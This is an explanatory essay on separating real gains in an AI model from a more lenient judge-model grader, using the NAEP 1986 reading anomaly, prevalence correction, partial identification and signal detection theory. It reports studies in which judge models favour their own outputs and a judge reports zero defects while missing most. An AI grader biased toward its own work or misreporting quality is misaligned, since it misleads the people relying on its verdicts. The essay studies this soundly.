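# Telling real improvement from a more lenient grader when the model and its grader change together

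## What goes wrong when the measure changes along with the thing measured?

Developers of AI systems usually test whether a change has helped by scoring the system's work before and after it. Open-ended work such as essays or research reports rarely has an answer key, so a second AI model often grades each piece as good enough or not. If both the quality of the work and the way the second model grades it have changed, a higher score may come from better work, more lenient grading, or both.

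Suppose a team retrains its report-writing model and, in the same month, updates the judge that marks the reports. The old judge passed 42% of the old model's reports, and the new judge passes 60% of the new model's. The team would like to say that the model has improved by 18 percentage points.

A few terms help explain why it can't yet. The *model* is the AI system whose work the team scores. The *intervention* is the change the team makes to improve the model. Here it is retraining, but it could also be a new prompt or a new set of skills. The *grader* is whatever turns a report into a score. Here it is a judge model, but it could also be a written rubric, a suite of automated tests or a reward model (a model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer). *Work quality* is how good the reports are by the standard the team wants the score to reflect. In this example, it is the share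 of reports that are truly acceptable, say those that an expert with enough time would sign off.

The team never sees that share directly. It sees only the pass rate, which depends on the quality of the work and on two properties of the grader. The *true-pass rate* is the share of acceptable reports that the grader passes, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of unacceptable reports that it passes. A perfect grader would have rates of 100% and 0%. The month's events may have changed the work quality and both grader rates. The 60% is an *endpoint score*, the new model's pass rate under the new grader, which the team compares with the old model's 42% under the old grader.

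A careful team will already test on *held-out data*, meaning tasks that the training never used, so that the model cannot score well by remembering answers. This doesn't guard against a change in the grader, because a grader that has become more lenient will pass more reports on new tasks too.

### What counts as a new grader

In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a feature they built for Threads, Meta's social network, that lets users ask in plain words for more or less of something in their feed. They use a judge model to decide whether a post fits the request. They define their instrument as the whole setup, although people tend to speak of "the judge" as a single model. The setup includes the model and its version, the prompt that instructs it, the rubric that sets out its criteria, the scale of marks it can give, the decoding settings, and the threshold for a pass.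 The decoding settings control how the judge gets its answer from the probabilities it computes, including how much chance is involved.

On this view, evidence that a grader works applies to the whole bundle, and changing any part puts that evidence in doubt. Wang and colleagues follow this rule. In a blinded audit of 296 pairs of requests and posts, they estimated that human raters agreed with 94.4% of the judge's "Relevant" labels (with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%). In a separate experiment, the same judge scored each post from 0 to 1, and they counted the posts that scored at least 0.8. They did not apply the 94.4% to this count, because the audit had tested the three-label scale and its strict gate, and nobody had tested the 0.8 cutoff. They reported the second result as "judge-qualified yield" and said that it was not human precision. Outsiders cannot fully check this work because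 Meta does not disclose the prompt, the model version or the decoding settings.

So the report-writing team has a new grader whether it swapped the judge model or only reworded two lines of the rubric. The rewording may be harmless, but the team would have to check.

Graders change for ordinary reasons, most of them good. Many teams use a judge model from a provider, which replaces it with a newer version. Sometimes a team notices that the rubric penalizes a correct way of citing a source, and corrects the rubric. Sometimes the model has improved so much that the old grader passes nearly everything. The grader then lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate good work from bad regardless of how strict the grader is, among strong outputs, and the team needs one that can still tell them apart. Some training methods also update the grader alongside the model by design.

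These reasons differ in how closely they tie the two changes together. A provider releases new judge versions on its own schedule, so a release coincides with a team's retraining only by accident. But a team that replaces its judge because the model has outgrown it will nearly always change both at about the same time. In that case, the model's progress regularly causes the two changes to be confused, and better scheduling won't prevent it.

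### Instrumentation

Researchers in education and psychology met this problem long before judge models existed. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) surveys the ways researchers compare people before and after a treatment and lists what can mislead them. The simplest design measures one group, treats it and measures it again, which is the form of the report-writing team's comparison. Campbell and Stanley introduced this design as a "bad example", but thought it worth using where nothing better is possible.

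Campbell and Stanley listed *instrumentation* among the rival explanations for a difference between two measurements. Instrumentation is a change in the calibration of the measuring instrument, or in the people who observe or score, that by itself changes the measurements. For example, the spring in a scale may stretch, or classroom observers may grow more skilled or more bored between visits. Essay graders may also shift their standards between the first batch and the last, so Campbell and Stanley suggested shuffling the early and late essays together and having the graders mark them without knowing which came first.

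*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a later textbook in the same tradition, distinguishes instrumentation from the effect of testing, since the two are easily confused. Testing can change the pupil, who may do better the second time because of practice. Instrumentation is a change in the measuring instrument, which can mimic the effect of a treatment even when the pupil is the same as before. One of the book's examples is the Dow Jones Industrial Average, whose component stocks may have changed so that the newer index reflects technology companies more than the older one did.

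Experimenters usually deal with rival explanations by random assignment. A coin toss decides which pupils get the new teaching and which carry on as usual. Both groups grow older, hear the same news and sit the same first test, so these influences should affect them about equally, and the difference between the groups shows the effect of the teaching. Campbell and Stanley agreed that this design can also control instrumentation, but only under certain conditions. These are easy to meet with a printed test. With human observers, each observer should score both groups, unless there are enough observers to assign them to sessions at random, and none should know which pupils had the treatment, because knowing could bias their ratings. Randomly assigning the pupils doesn't control how their work is scored afterwards. If a strict scorer marks one group's work and a mild scorer marks the other's,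 the groups' scores will differ even if the coin toss was fair.

A measure can also change in a less obvious way, without anyone editing it. *A Framework for Addressing Instrumentation Biases When Using Observation Systems* (2022) deals with studies in which raters watch lessons and score the teaching against a rubric. Some programmes coach teachers with a rubric and then use the same rubric to measure whether the coaching worked. Suppose one item treats students' expressions of positive emotion as a sign of a good classroom climate. Coached teachers who tell their students to smile more will presumably raise their scores without improving the climate. The relation between score and quality has then changed, but only among the coached teachers. The paper says that randomisation does not protect against biases of this kind. Randomisation cannot cancel an error that the treatment itself produces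 in one group.

Shadish and colleagues advise researchers to avoid replacing an instrument in the middle of a study. If that is unavoidable, they recommend keeping the old instrument as well as the new one, where feasible, and calibrating one against the other.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-documented case of what goes wrong when the measure changes comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a testing programme that the US Congress requires. In the 1980s it tested a national sample of about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 in reading and other subjects to track trends over time. Reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds dropped steeply between the 1984 and 1986 assessments.

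*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials did not believe the fall in reading scores, so they held back a trend study due in September 1987 and started looking for a fault. Evidence from outside the scores in question made them suspicious. The 13-year-olds' results looked normal, as did those of the other tests in the battery, and commercial test publishers and state testing offices told officials that their own reading tests had shown no similar fall. None of this proved that the test was at fault. Chester Finn, the assistant secretary responsible for research at the Education Department, pointed out that until someone found the cause, it remained possible that students' reading had actually worsened.

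Officials struggled at first to explain the fall. They considered the statistical procedures, the sampling, the types of questions, and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, published its technical inquiry as *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). The researchers ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out that changes to the assessment had produced the fall. They concluded that the existing data gave no way to estimate the size of those changes' effect. The report-writing team is in the same position, because its 42% and 60% come from two different instruments with nothing to connect them.

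Much about the test had changed. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had described plans that included a new definition of which ages were eligible and a move from three testing periods in the school year to a single one in spring. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that an expert panel appointed by the Education Department found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had faced more background questions. The reading questions also appeared in a different order and context. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) later called such changes "seemingly insubstantial", which is fair, because a designer could have approved any of them without thinking that the test now measured something else.

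The panel's majority blamed the test's design and administration. The gap between strong and weak readers had widened since 1984, and the majority suggested that the changes to the test had hurt weaker pupils most, lowering the averages. It also questioned the 1984 baseline for 17-year-olds. Stiffer graduation rules in 1983 might have pushed more pupils to drop out, which would have raised the average of those who stayed. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such large declines.

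That argument rested on plausibility until NAEP ran an experiment in 1988, giving the 1984 test to one group of pupils and the 1986 test to another. Because both groups were tested in the same year, a change in pupils' reading over time can't explain a gap between their scores. If the groups are comparable, the gap measures the difference between the tests. Analysts can then estimate how much of the fall from 1984 to 1986 the change of test would have produced by itself.

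*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) attributed the steep fall mainly to the assessors' placing 1984 questions in a different context in 1986, according to Rothman's summary in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). After correction, average reading still showed a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, but by 1988 it was back at its 1984 level. Chall was therefore partly right about the direction, though a lasting change in how schools teach is a poor explanation for a slight dip that reversed within two years. The report conceded that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend. The report's general lesson was "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and it advised using new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two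 consecutive assessments.

The parallel with AI graders is imperfect, because NAEP changed the conditions under which pupils sat the test, whereas a new judge changes the marking of finished work. This gives the AI team one advantage: if it has kept its old model's reports, it can have the new judge grade them at any time, while NAEP could not retest the pupils of 1984 as they were then.

### Why the lesson is hard to follow

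Zwick wrote that an assessment has to measure change in performance while keeping up with advances in the curriculum and in testing technology. A team that followed the advice literally would never change its grader, and a test that never changes keeps measuring what mattered when it was written.

NAEP responded to this problem by splitting its assessment in two. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a main assessment that follows current thinking about what schools should teach, and a long-term trend assessment that keeps the same booklets and procedures. The split costs money, and the two assessments do not always agree. In writing, for instance, the main assessment showed larger relative gains among high-school pupils than the trend assessment did. Even unchanged questions can become easier or harder over time. Kolen repeats Zwick's example of a science question on acid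 rain that NAEP used in four assessments from 1978 to 1988. The question became easier over the decade, presumably because acid rain was in the news, without any matching rise in pupils' grasp of science.

A changed grader may show *leniency*, a lower bar for passing that lets through more work of every quality, but it can also be harsher than its predecessor, or harsher on some work and milder on other work. In 1986, NAEP's altered instrument erred downward for the 9- and 17-year-olds, making a slight dip look like a collapse. For the 13-year-olds it may have erred upward, since the first analysis showed a slight improvement and the later one a slight decline. If the report-writing team's new judge is stricter than the old one, the reports have improved by more than the rise from 42% to 60% suggests, and a manager who lowers the figure on the assumption that new judges are lenient will be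 correcting in the wrong direction.

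## Why can the final score not show which of the two improved?

A short formula gives the pass rate in terms of the work quality, q, and the grader's true-pass rate, t, and false-pass rate, f. The judge passes a share t of the acceptable reports, which adds q·t to the pass rate. It also passes a share f of the unacceptable ones, which adds (1 − q)·f. The pass rate p is the sum:

p = q·t + (1 − q)·f

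Suppose 40% of the old model's reports were acceptable, and the old judge passed 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Acceptable reports then contributed 0.40 × 0.90 = 36 percentage points and unacceptable ones 0.60 × 0.10 = 6 points, which add up to the 42% the team recorded.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for screening tests, with infected people in place of acceptable reports and a positive result in place of a pass. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied that adjustment to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simplest example, the judge passes every answer, so every model scores 100% whatever its true accuracy. In a milder one, the judge passes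 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so it overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. They warn that errors like these may explain some reported improvements.

### Three worlds that all give 60%

After the retraining and the change of judge, the team sees 60%. At least three quite different states of affairs would produce that figure.

| | Acceptable reports (q) | True-pass rate (t) | False-pass rate (f) | Passes from acceptable reports | Passes from unacceptable reports | Pass rate (p) |
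|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 90% | 10% | 36 points | 6 points | 42% |
| Better work, same grader | 62.5% | 90% | 10% | 56.25 points | 3.75 points | 60% |
| Same work, laxer grader | 40% | 90% | 40% | 36 points | 24 points | 60% |
| Worse work, much laxer grader | 30% | 95% | 45% | 28.5 points | 31.5 points | 60% |

If the work is better and the grader has not changed, the share of acceptable reports has risen by 22.5 points, more than the 18-point rise in the score. The score rises less because the grader makes mistakes. Turning an unacceptable report into an acceptable one raises its chance of a pass from 10% to 90%, so each one-point rise in the share of acceptable reports adds only 0.8 points to the score.

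If only the grader has changed, the retraining did not improve the model. The new grader passes 40% of unacceptable reports, while the old one passed 10%. Unacceptable reports make up 60% of the work, so the extra passes add 18 percentage points to the score.

In the scenario where the work got worse, the retrained model writes a quarter fewer acceptable reports, and more than half of the reports that pass should have failed. The team should go back to the old model, but it sees the same 60% score that would justify releasing the new one if the work had improved.

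Scores have pointed in the wrong direction in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when two judge models graded the same answers, their raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones and better at telling Qwen's apart. Unlike the report-writing team's grader, neither judge was updated between the two models, but the arithmetic is the same because the two pass rates had different values of t and f.

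### Why more data does not help

Statisticians would say that the new q is *not identified*, meaning that even if the team knew the new pass rate p exactly, it could not work out q, because different combinations of q, t and f give the same p. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates this problem from sampling error, a distinction he traces to the economist Koopmans in 1949. Koopmans imagined that the researcher has unlimited observations and asked what would still be unknown. Sampling error would disappear, but an identification problem would remain, and Manski notes that only better data, not more data, can reduce it.

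If the team scored 200 reports, its 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 20,000 reports, the margin shrinks to about 0.7. The team could also repeat the retraining with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, to check that its result wasn't due to chance. Both are good practice, but if the new model's work is no better and the judge is laxer, each new batch of tasks and each similar run will also score about 60%. All three worlds produce that score, so measuring it more precisely can't show which one the team is in. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about testing changes to products built on language models: if a judge applies different standards to two versions of a system, more tasks only make a biased estimate more precise.

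Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not generally help either. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that voting makes the judge more accurate on kinds of work where it is usually right and less accurate where it is usually wrong. The bias in the overall score can therefore grow or shrink.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to judges' verdicts on pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a quality and adds a bonus if its wording is elaborate. The researchers wanted to estimate the bonus and subtract it. But lowering the bonus and raising the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, every size of bonus fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons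 made no difference. Getting a single "debiased" ranking from such data therefore requires an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without some restriction on the grader's errors, pass-or-fail verdicts are consistent with any share of good reports from 0 to 100%. If the grader passes good and bad reports at the same rate, 60%, the overall pass rate will be 60% however many of the reports are good. It isn't enough to assume that good reports pass at least as often as bad ones, because equal rates satisfy that assumption too. A panel of several grader models has the same weakness, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues also show that under assumptions this weak, a valid 95% confidence interval for the share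 of good reports would have to run from 0 to 100% at least nine times out of ten.

### What limits on the grader's errors would buy

The team can do better if it knows something about the new judge. The formula rearranges to p = f + q·(t − f), and solving for q gives

q = (p − f) / (t − f)

With t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, a pass rate of 60% means that 62.5% of the reports are acceptable. If f is 0.40 instead, the same pass rate means that 40% are. If t and f are equal, the formula divides by zero, because the judge then passes the same share of reports however many are acceptable.

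Suppose the team is confident only that t lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and f between 0.05 and 0.40. At a pass rate of 0.60, a higher t or f means a lower q, because a more generous judge can produce the same pass rate from fewer acceptable reports. The strictest judge in these ranges gives the highest q, (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.69, and the most generous gives the lowest, (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.36. The share of acceptable reports, which was 40% before, may therefore have risen by as much as about 29 points, stayed the same or fallen by as much as about 4 points.

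Manski calls a quantity *partially identified* when the data and assumptions narrow its possible values to a range but not to a single value. Sampling error widens that range. If the team scored only 200 reports, allowing for sampling error in the 60% would widen the range to roughly 0.24 to 0.77. With 20,000 reports, it would be about 0.35 to 0.70. Scoring more reports cannot make the range narrower than 0.36 to 0.69.

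The team could narrow the range by assuming tighter limits on t and f, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The most tempting assumption, that the new judge has the old judge's error rates, takes for granted that the grader did not change, which is what the team needed to find out. With those rates, t = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the formula returns 62.5%.

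A less obvious mistake is to assume that the share of passing reports that are acceptable is at least as high under the new judge as under the old one. That share depends on q as well as on the judge, so the assumption is partly about the work. Under the old judge, the share was 36 out of 42, or 86%. A team that took 86% as a minimum for the 60% of reports that now pass would conclude that q is at least 51% and the model has improved. But if the work is the same and the new judge is laxer, the share has dropped to 36 out of 60. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, makes a similar criticism of work on COVID-19 that started from the share of negative results that were correct. That share depends on how many people are infected, so limits on it partly determine the infection rate in advance. He preferred to put limits on the test's sensitivity,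 the equivalent of t.

The same literature shows that even a wide range can settle a question if all of it lies on one side of the relevant threshold. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) could only narrow the share of people in Illinois who had been infected by 6 April 2020 to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Yet with his own assumptions about testing, Stoye could conclude that the fatality rate among infected people in Italy was well above that of influenza by mid-April, when many were speculating that it wasn't. The team's threshold is the old 40%, and its range includes values on both sides of it.

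Human labels can be used to estimate t and f, but this adds some uncertainty. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) discuss an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged about 3% of uninfected people. Because most of the survey participants were uninfected, even this low false-positive rate had a large effect, and the corrected estimate was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

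Edwards and colleagues add that comparing groups requires error rates for each group, unless there is good reason to think the rates are the same. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the corrected estimates put it 33 and 21.8 points behind.

### Why the score cannot validate the grader either

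The team can learn a little about the new judge from the 60% itself. The pass rate is a weighted average of t and f, so it lies between them. If the judge passes acceptable reports more often than unacceptable ones, t is at least 60% and f is at most 60%. This rules out some very bad judges, but all three worlds remain possible.

There is a more ambitious argument, which is attractive when the judge had a part in the training. Suppose that the team used the new judge's verdicts to choose the examples for the retraining. Someone who wants to defend both the model and the judge could then reason as follows:

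1. The new judge passes 60% of the new model's reports, up from the 42% recorded before.
2. The new judge's verdicts are accurate.
3. So the new model writes better reports.
4. A judge can train a model to write better reports only if its verdicts are accurate.
5. So the new judge's verdicts are accurate.

The argument assumes its own conclusion. Its only evidence is the pair of pass rates, which gives someone who doubted the judge's accuracy at the start no reason to believe in it. The claim that only an accurate judge can train a better model is also doubtful, because the model might have improved despite a poor judge if the retraining included better source material.

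In the formula, every permitted pair of values for t and f gives some q that reproduces the 60% score exactly. The defender assumes values for t and f, calculates q from the score, and then takes that q as evidence that the assumed values were right. This check cannot fail, so the argument always seems to work. Someone who assumed that f was 0.40 would calculate that q was 40% and find the figures just as consistent.

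A judge that passes everything is the clearest counterexample. Any model it trains will score 100%, so by this argument it would be the best judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a less extreme case from a system in use, in which a judge found no defects in one batch of an AI agent's work, although by the paper's measurements it recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns it should have caught. The paper concludes that a defect rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless humans also check the work.

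The team cannot yet make even the modest claim that training taught the model to satisfy the new judge, because the 42% came from the old judge. It would also need the new judge's score for the old reports. Getting that score is one part of crossed scoring, in which both graders score both sets of work.

Agreement between the new grader and another judge does not by itself show that the new grader is accurate, since the two may share the same faults. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of answers could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in one popular benchmark. Graders can therefore agree quite often without assessing the substance of the answers. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) describes the same problem in medicine,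 where researchers validate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. If this narrows the new test's error rates only to a range, any disease rate that depends on them also has only a range.

Using the judge to make decisions can also make the circularity harder to notice. Schultzberg considers a company that releases changes with high judge scores, drops those with low scores and runs live experiments only on the rest. The company has real outcomes for all the changes it made before adopting this rule, but none for those it has since released because of their high scores. If high scores stopped leading to better results for users, the remaining experiments might not reveal it. Schultzberg recommends also running live experiments on a random fraction of the high-scoring changes.

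### Must a large gain be at least partly real?

A reader could accept all this and still reasonably doubt that all 18 points came from the grader. They might think that the grader became a bit more lenient, but that the model surely improved somewhat too.

This may well be true, but it requires an assumption about f. Chen and colleagues give the bound that applies when the only known limit is a ceiling on the false-pass rate. The worst case is a judge that passes all acceptable reports, and if f is no higher than some ceiling F, then

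q ≥ (p − F) / (1 − F)

With p = 0.60, the right-hand side is above the old 40% only if F is below one third. So the team can say that the model improved if it has good evidence that the new judge passes fewer than a third of unacceptable reports. If it can show that f is at most 20%, then at least half of the new reports are acceptable, and the model has improved by at least 10 points. If it also assumes that t is still 90%, any f below 40% is enough to show improvement. Without a limit on f, no gain in the score is enough, because even a score of 100% is compatible with unchanged work.

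The objection is right that larger gains are harder to attribute to a more lenient judge alone. If the score had risen to 90% with no change in the work, the new judge would have to be passing at least 83% of unacceptable reports, and a team member who read a few dozen of the passing reports would probably notice. A rise to 60% requires a much smaller change in the judge, from passing one unacceptable report in ten to passing between a third and two fifths of them. The team may also have reasons outside the score to expect improvement, for example if experts confirmed gains after earlier, similar retraining. Those are reasons to think that q rose, but they were just as strong before anyone saw the 60% score.

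## In what ways can a grader change, and how far does each move the score?

In the scenario where only the grader changed, the new judge passed 40% of unacceptable reports, up from 10%, but no more of the acceptable ones. Leniency alone would have raised both pass rates, so the judge has also become worse at telling acceptable reports from unacceptable ones. A team can correct for leniency by raising the pass mark, but no pass mark will restore the judge's ability to tell the reports apart.

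### Leniency and discrimination

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Applied to grading, the theory assumes that the grader sees some amount of evidence that a report is good and passes the report if that evidence exceeds a bar. Acceptable reports show more evidence on average than unacceptable ones, but the two groups overlap, so any bar will fail some good reports or pass some bad ones. As *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains, a more lenient grader sets a lower bar, which raises both the hit rate (here, t) and the false alarm rate (here, f).

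The *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, measured in units of their spread. It expresses the grader's discrimination as a number. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means a lenient grader. If the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread, the formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, are

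d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(t) + z(f)]

where z(t) is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share t of the curve below it. For the old grader, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. The table shows what happens to the pass rate if 40% of the reports are acceptable throughout and only the grader changes.

| Grader | t | f | d′ | c | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
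| Old grader | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 42% |
| Lower bar only | 98% | 34% | 2.56 | −0.88 | 60% |
| Lower bar and less discrimination | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 60% |
| Less discrimination only | 78% | 22% | 1.53 | 0 | 44% |

Lowering the bar alone can therefore produce the whole 18-point rise, but it would also have cut the share of acceptable reports wrongly failed from 10% to about 2%. Losing discrimination alone moves the score much less. A grader with its bar at the midpoint and no discrimination passes half of all reports, so losing discrimination pulls the pass rate towards 50% and cannot take it to 60%. Gaining discrimination pulls the pass rate towards 40%, because a perfect grader would pass only the 40% of reports that are acceptable. A team that switched to a much better grader could therefore see its score fall by two points with no change in the reports.

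How much of a change counts as leniency depends on the assumed model of grading. *Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a simpler model than signal detection theory, in which the judge gives the correct verdict with some probability and otherwise tosses a weighted coin. Under that model, the old grader gives the correct verdict 80% of the time and tosses a fair coin the other 20%. Even if the coin always came up "pass", t would be 100% and f only 20%, and the pass rate on unchanged work would be 52%. Leniency alone therefore can't explain a score of 60% under this model, though it can under signal detection theory. The team can't tell which model is right from one pair of error rates. If the grader gives marks rather than verdicts, the team can compute t and f at several pass marks and see which model fits.

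In practice, changes to a grader often move both its criterion, or bar, and its sensitivity. In an experiment on detecting grader changes, *Who Drifted* (2026) made a judge harsher without replacing the model by telling it to penalize every error it noticed and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. This is about as close as a prompt can come to moving the criterion alone. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether raising a model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its answers, would act like a criterion shift. Across 168,000 trials with three models, raising the temperature both moved the criterion and increased sensitivity.

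Teams usually choose judges by how well their marks correlate with human marks, but correlation doesn't measure leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judge models marked the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average marks of the harshest and mildest judges differed by 219 points. Adding 200 points to every mark changes the pass rate but not the correlation. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human marks but failed on the marks of one of the harsher judges.

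### Errors that depend on whose work it is

A single pair of values for t and f cannot describe a grader that makes different mistakes on different models' work, as the judges in Fiedler's biology comparison did. Suppose the new judge still passes only 10% of unacceptable reports by the old model and other writers, but passes 40% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model's citations look more careful than they are. The judge's d′ is then 1.53 on the new model's reports and 2.56 on everyone else's, and no single severity value is right for both. A team that measured the judge's error rates on other writers' reports would again estimate that 62.5% of the new model's reports were acceptable, when the true figure was still 40%.

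A *co-adapted grader* is a grader whose errors have come to favour the output of the model it was developed with. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a team edits its rubric every time it catches the judge failing a good report by the current model. These edits would remove wrongful fails in that model's style but leave the wrongful passes, which people are less likely to complain about.

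The best evidence that a grader's error rate can depend on whose work it grades comes from judges that grade their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade their own and one another's work against criteria that a program can check. For one source, the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, the judge had to say whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The researchers divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own failures by its average false-pass rate on the failures of unrelated models, so a judge that didn't favour its own work would have a ratio of 1. Most had a higher ratio, from 1.2 for Llama 4 Scout to 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and its ratio is presumably so large in part because it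 so rarely passed other models' failures.

Some of this could arise without favouritism, because a strong model's mistakes are subtler than a weak model's and any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared only pieces of work that the twelve judges together found about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and fell to zero in the easiest. The explanation fits gpt-oss-120B better, since its ratio dropped to about 1.1 in the hardest band. Not every judge favoured itself. On the programming problems, the largest Qwen model had a ratio of 0.83, with an interval that included 1.

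They also looked at medical conversations, where the criteria are matters of judgement and the reference was a majority vote of five judges. Even after they subtracted GPT-5's average leniency towards all twelve models, it overrated itself by nearly 5 points out of 100 and underrated the largest Gemma model by nearly 3, leaving a gap of more than 7 points between the two. None of these judges was co-adapted with a model it graded, so the experiment shows that a grader can have such errors but not whether co-adaptation produces them.

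### Three ways a replacement judge can differ

A team that replaces its judge needs to know which kind of change it has bought. The most detailed experiment on this is by Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, who had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. They describe a judge with the formula

s = g(w·z + b)

Here z lists the assessments of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and w·z is the weighted sum. The offset b shifts that sum by the same amount for every proposal, and the increasing function g turns the result into a score. A new version of the judge can differ in b, w or g, and each difference causes a different kind of failure.

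Changing b moves the *origin* of the scale, so every proposal gains or loses the same amount before g is applied, and their order stays the same. This is pure leniency or severity, and a team can correct it by converting old scores to the new scale.

Changing the weight a grader gives each criterion can change the order of the reports. Suppose report A earns 8 for evidence and 4 for novelty, and report B earns 5 and 7. A grader that gives evidence 70% of the weight puts A ahead by 6.8 to 5.6, and one that gives novelty 70% puts B ahead by 6.4 to 5.2. No conversion from old overall scores to new ones can fix this. A third report that earned 6.8 on both criteria would tie with A under the old weights and beat it by 1.6 points under the new ones, so the team can't work out a report's new score from its old one and has to grade the work again.

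If g becomes nearly flat over the range where most proposals lie, the judge loses *resolution* and gives almost all of them the same score. A team should not use such a judge, because no conversion can recover the differences between those proposals from their scores.

We can't determine b, w and g from the data, because nobody observes z. But Zhang and Yang could identify the kind of change by whether the average shifted, the order changed, or scores piled up on one value.

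### What happened when only the judge changed

The experiment used 348 proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified their risks. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, with 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The judges were three pairs of models with public weights: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Zhang and Yang fixed each model's exact weights and gave both versions in a pair the same proposals and rubric, so any difference in the scores came from the judge or from chance. They also preregistered the study, recording their prompts, tests and analysis code before seeing the results of each stage. They logged 17 later amendments and labelled the tests they had not planned in advance.

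Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.31 standard deviations (SD) of the scores on the anchors and by 0.33 SD on a separate pool of 220 proposals, where the 95% interval was 0.24 to 0.43. It was also better at telling proposals apart. The gap between its scores for clean and flawed anchors, in units of the spread within each group, rose from 1.88 to 3.17. This measure is similar to d′, but it is rough because there were only 12 anchors of each kind. A judge can therefore become more lenient and more discerning in the same update, and a team that rejected Qwen 3.6 for its leniency would lose the more discerning judge.

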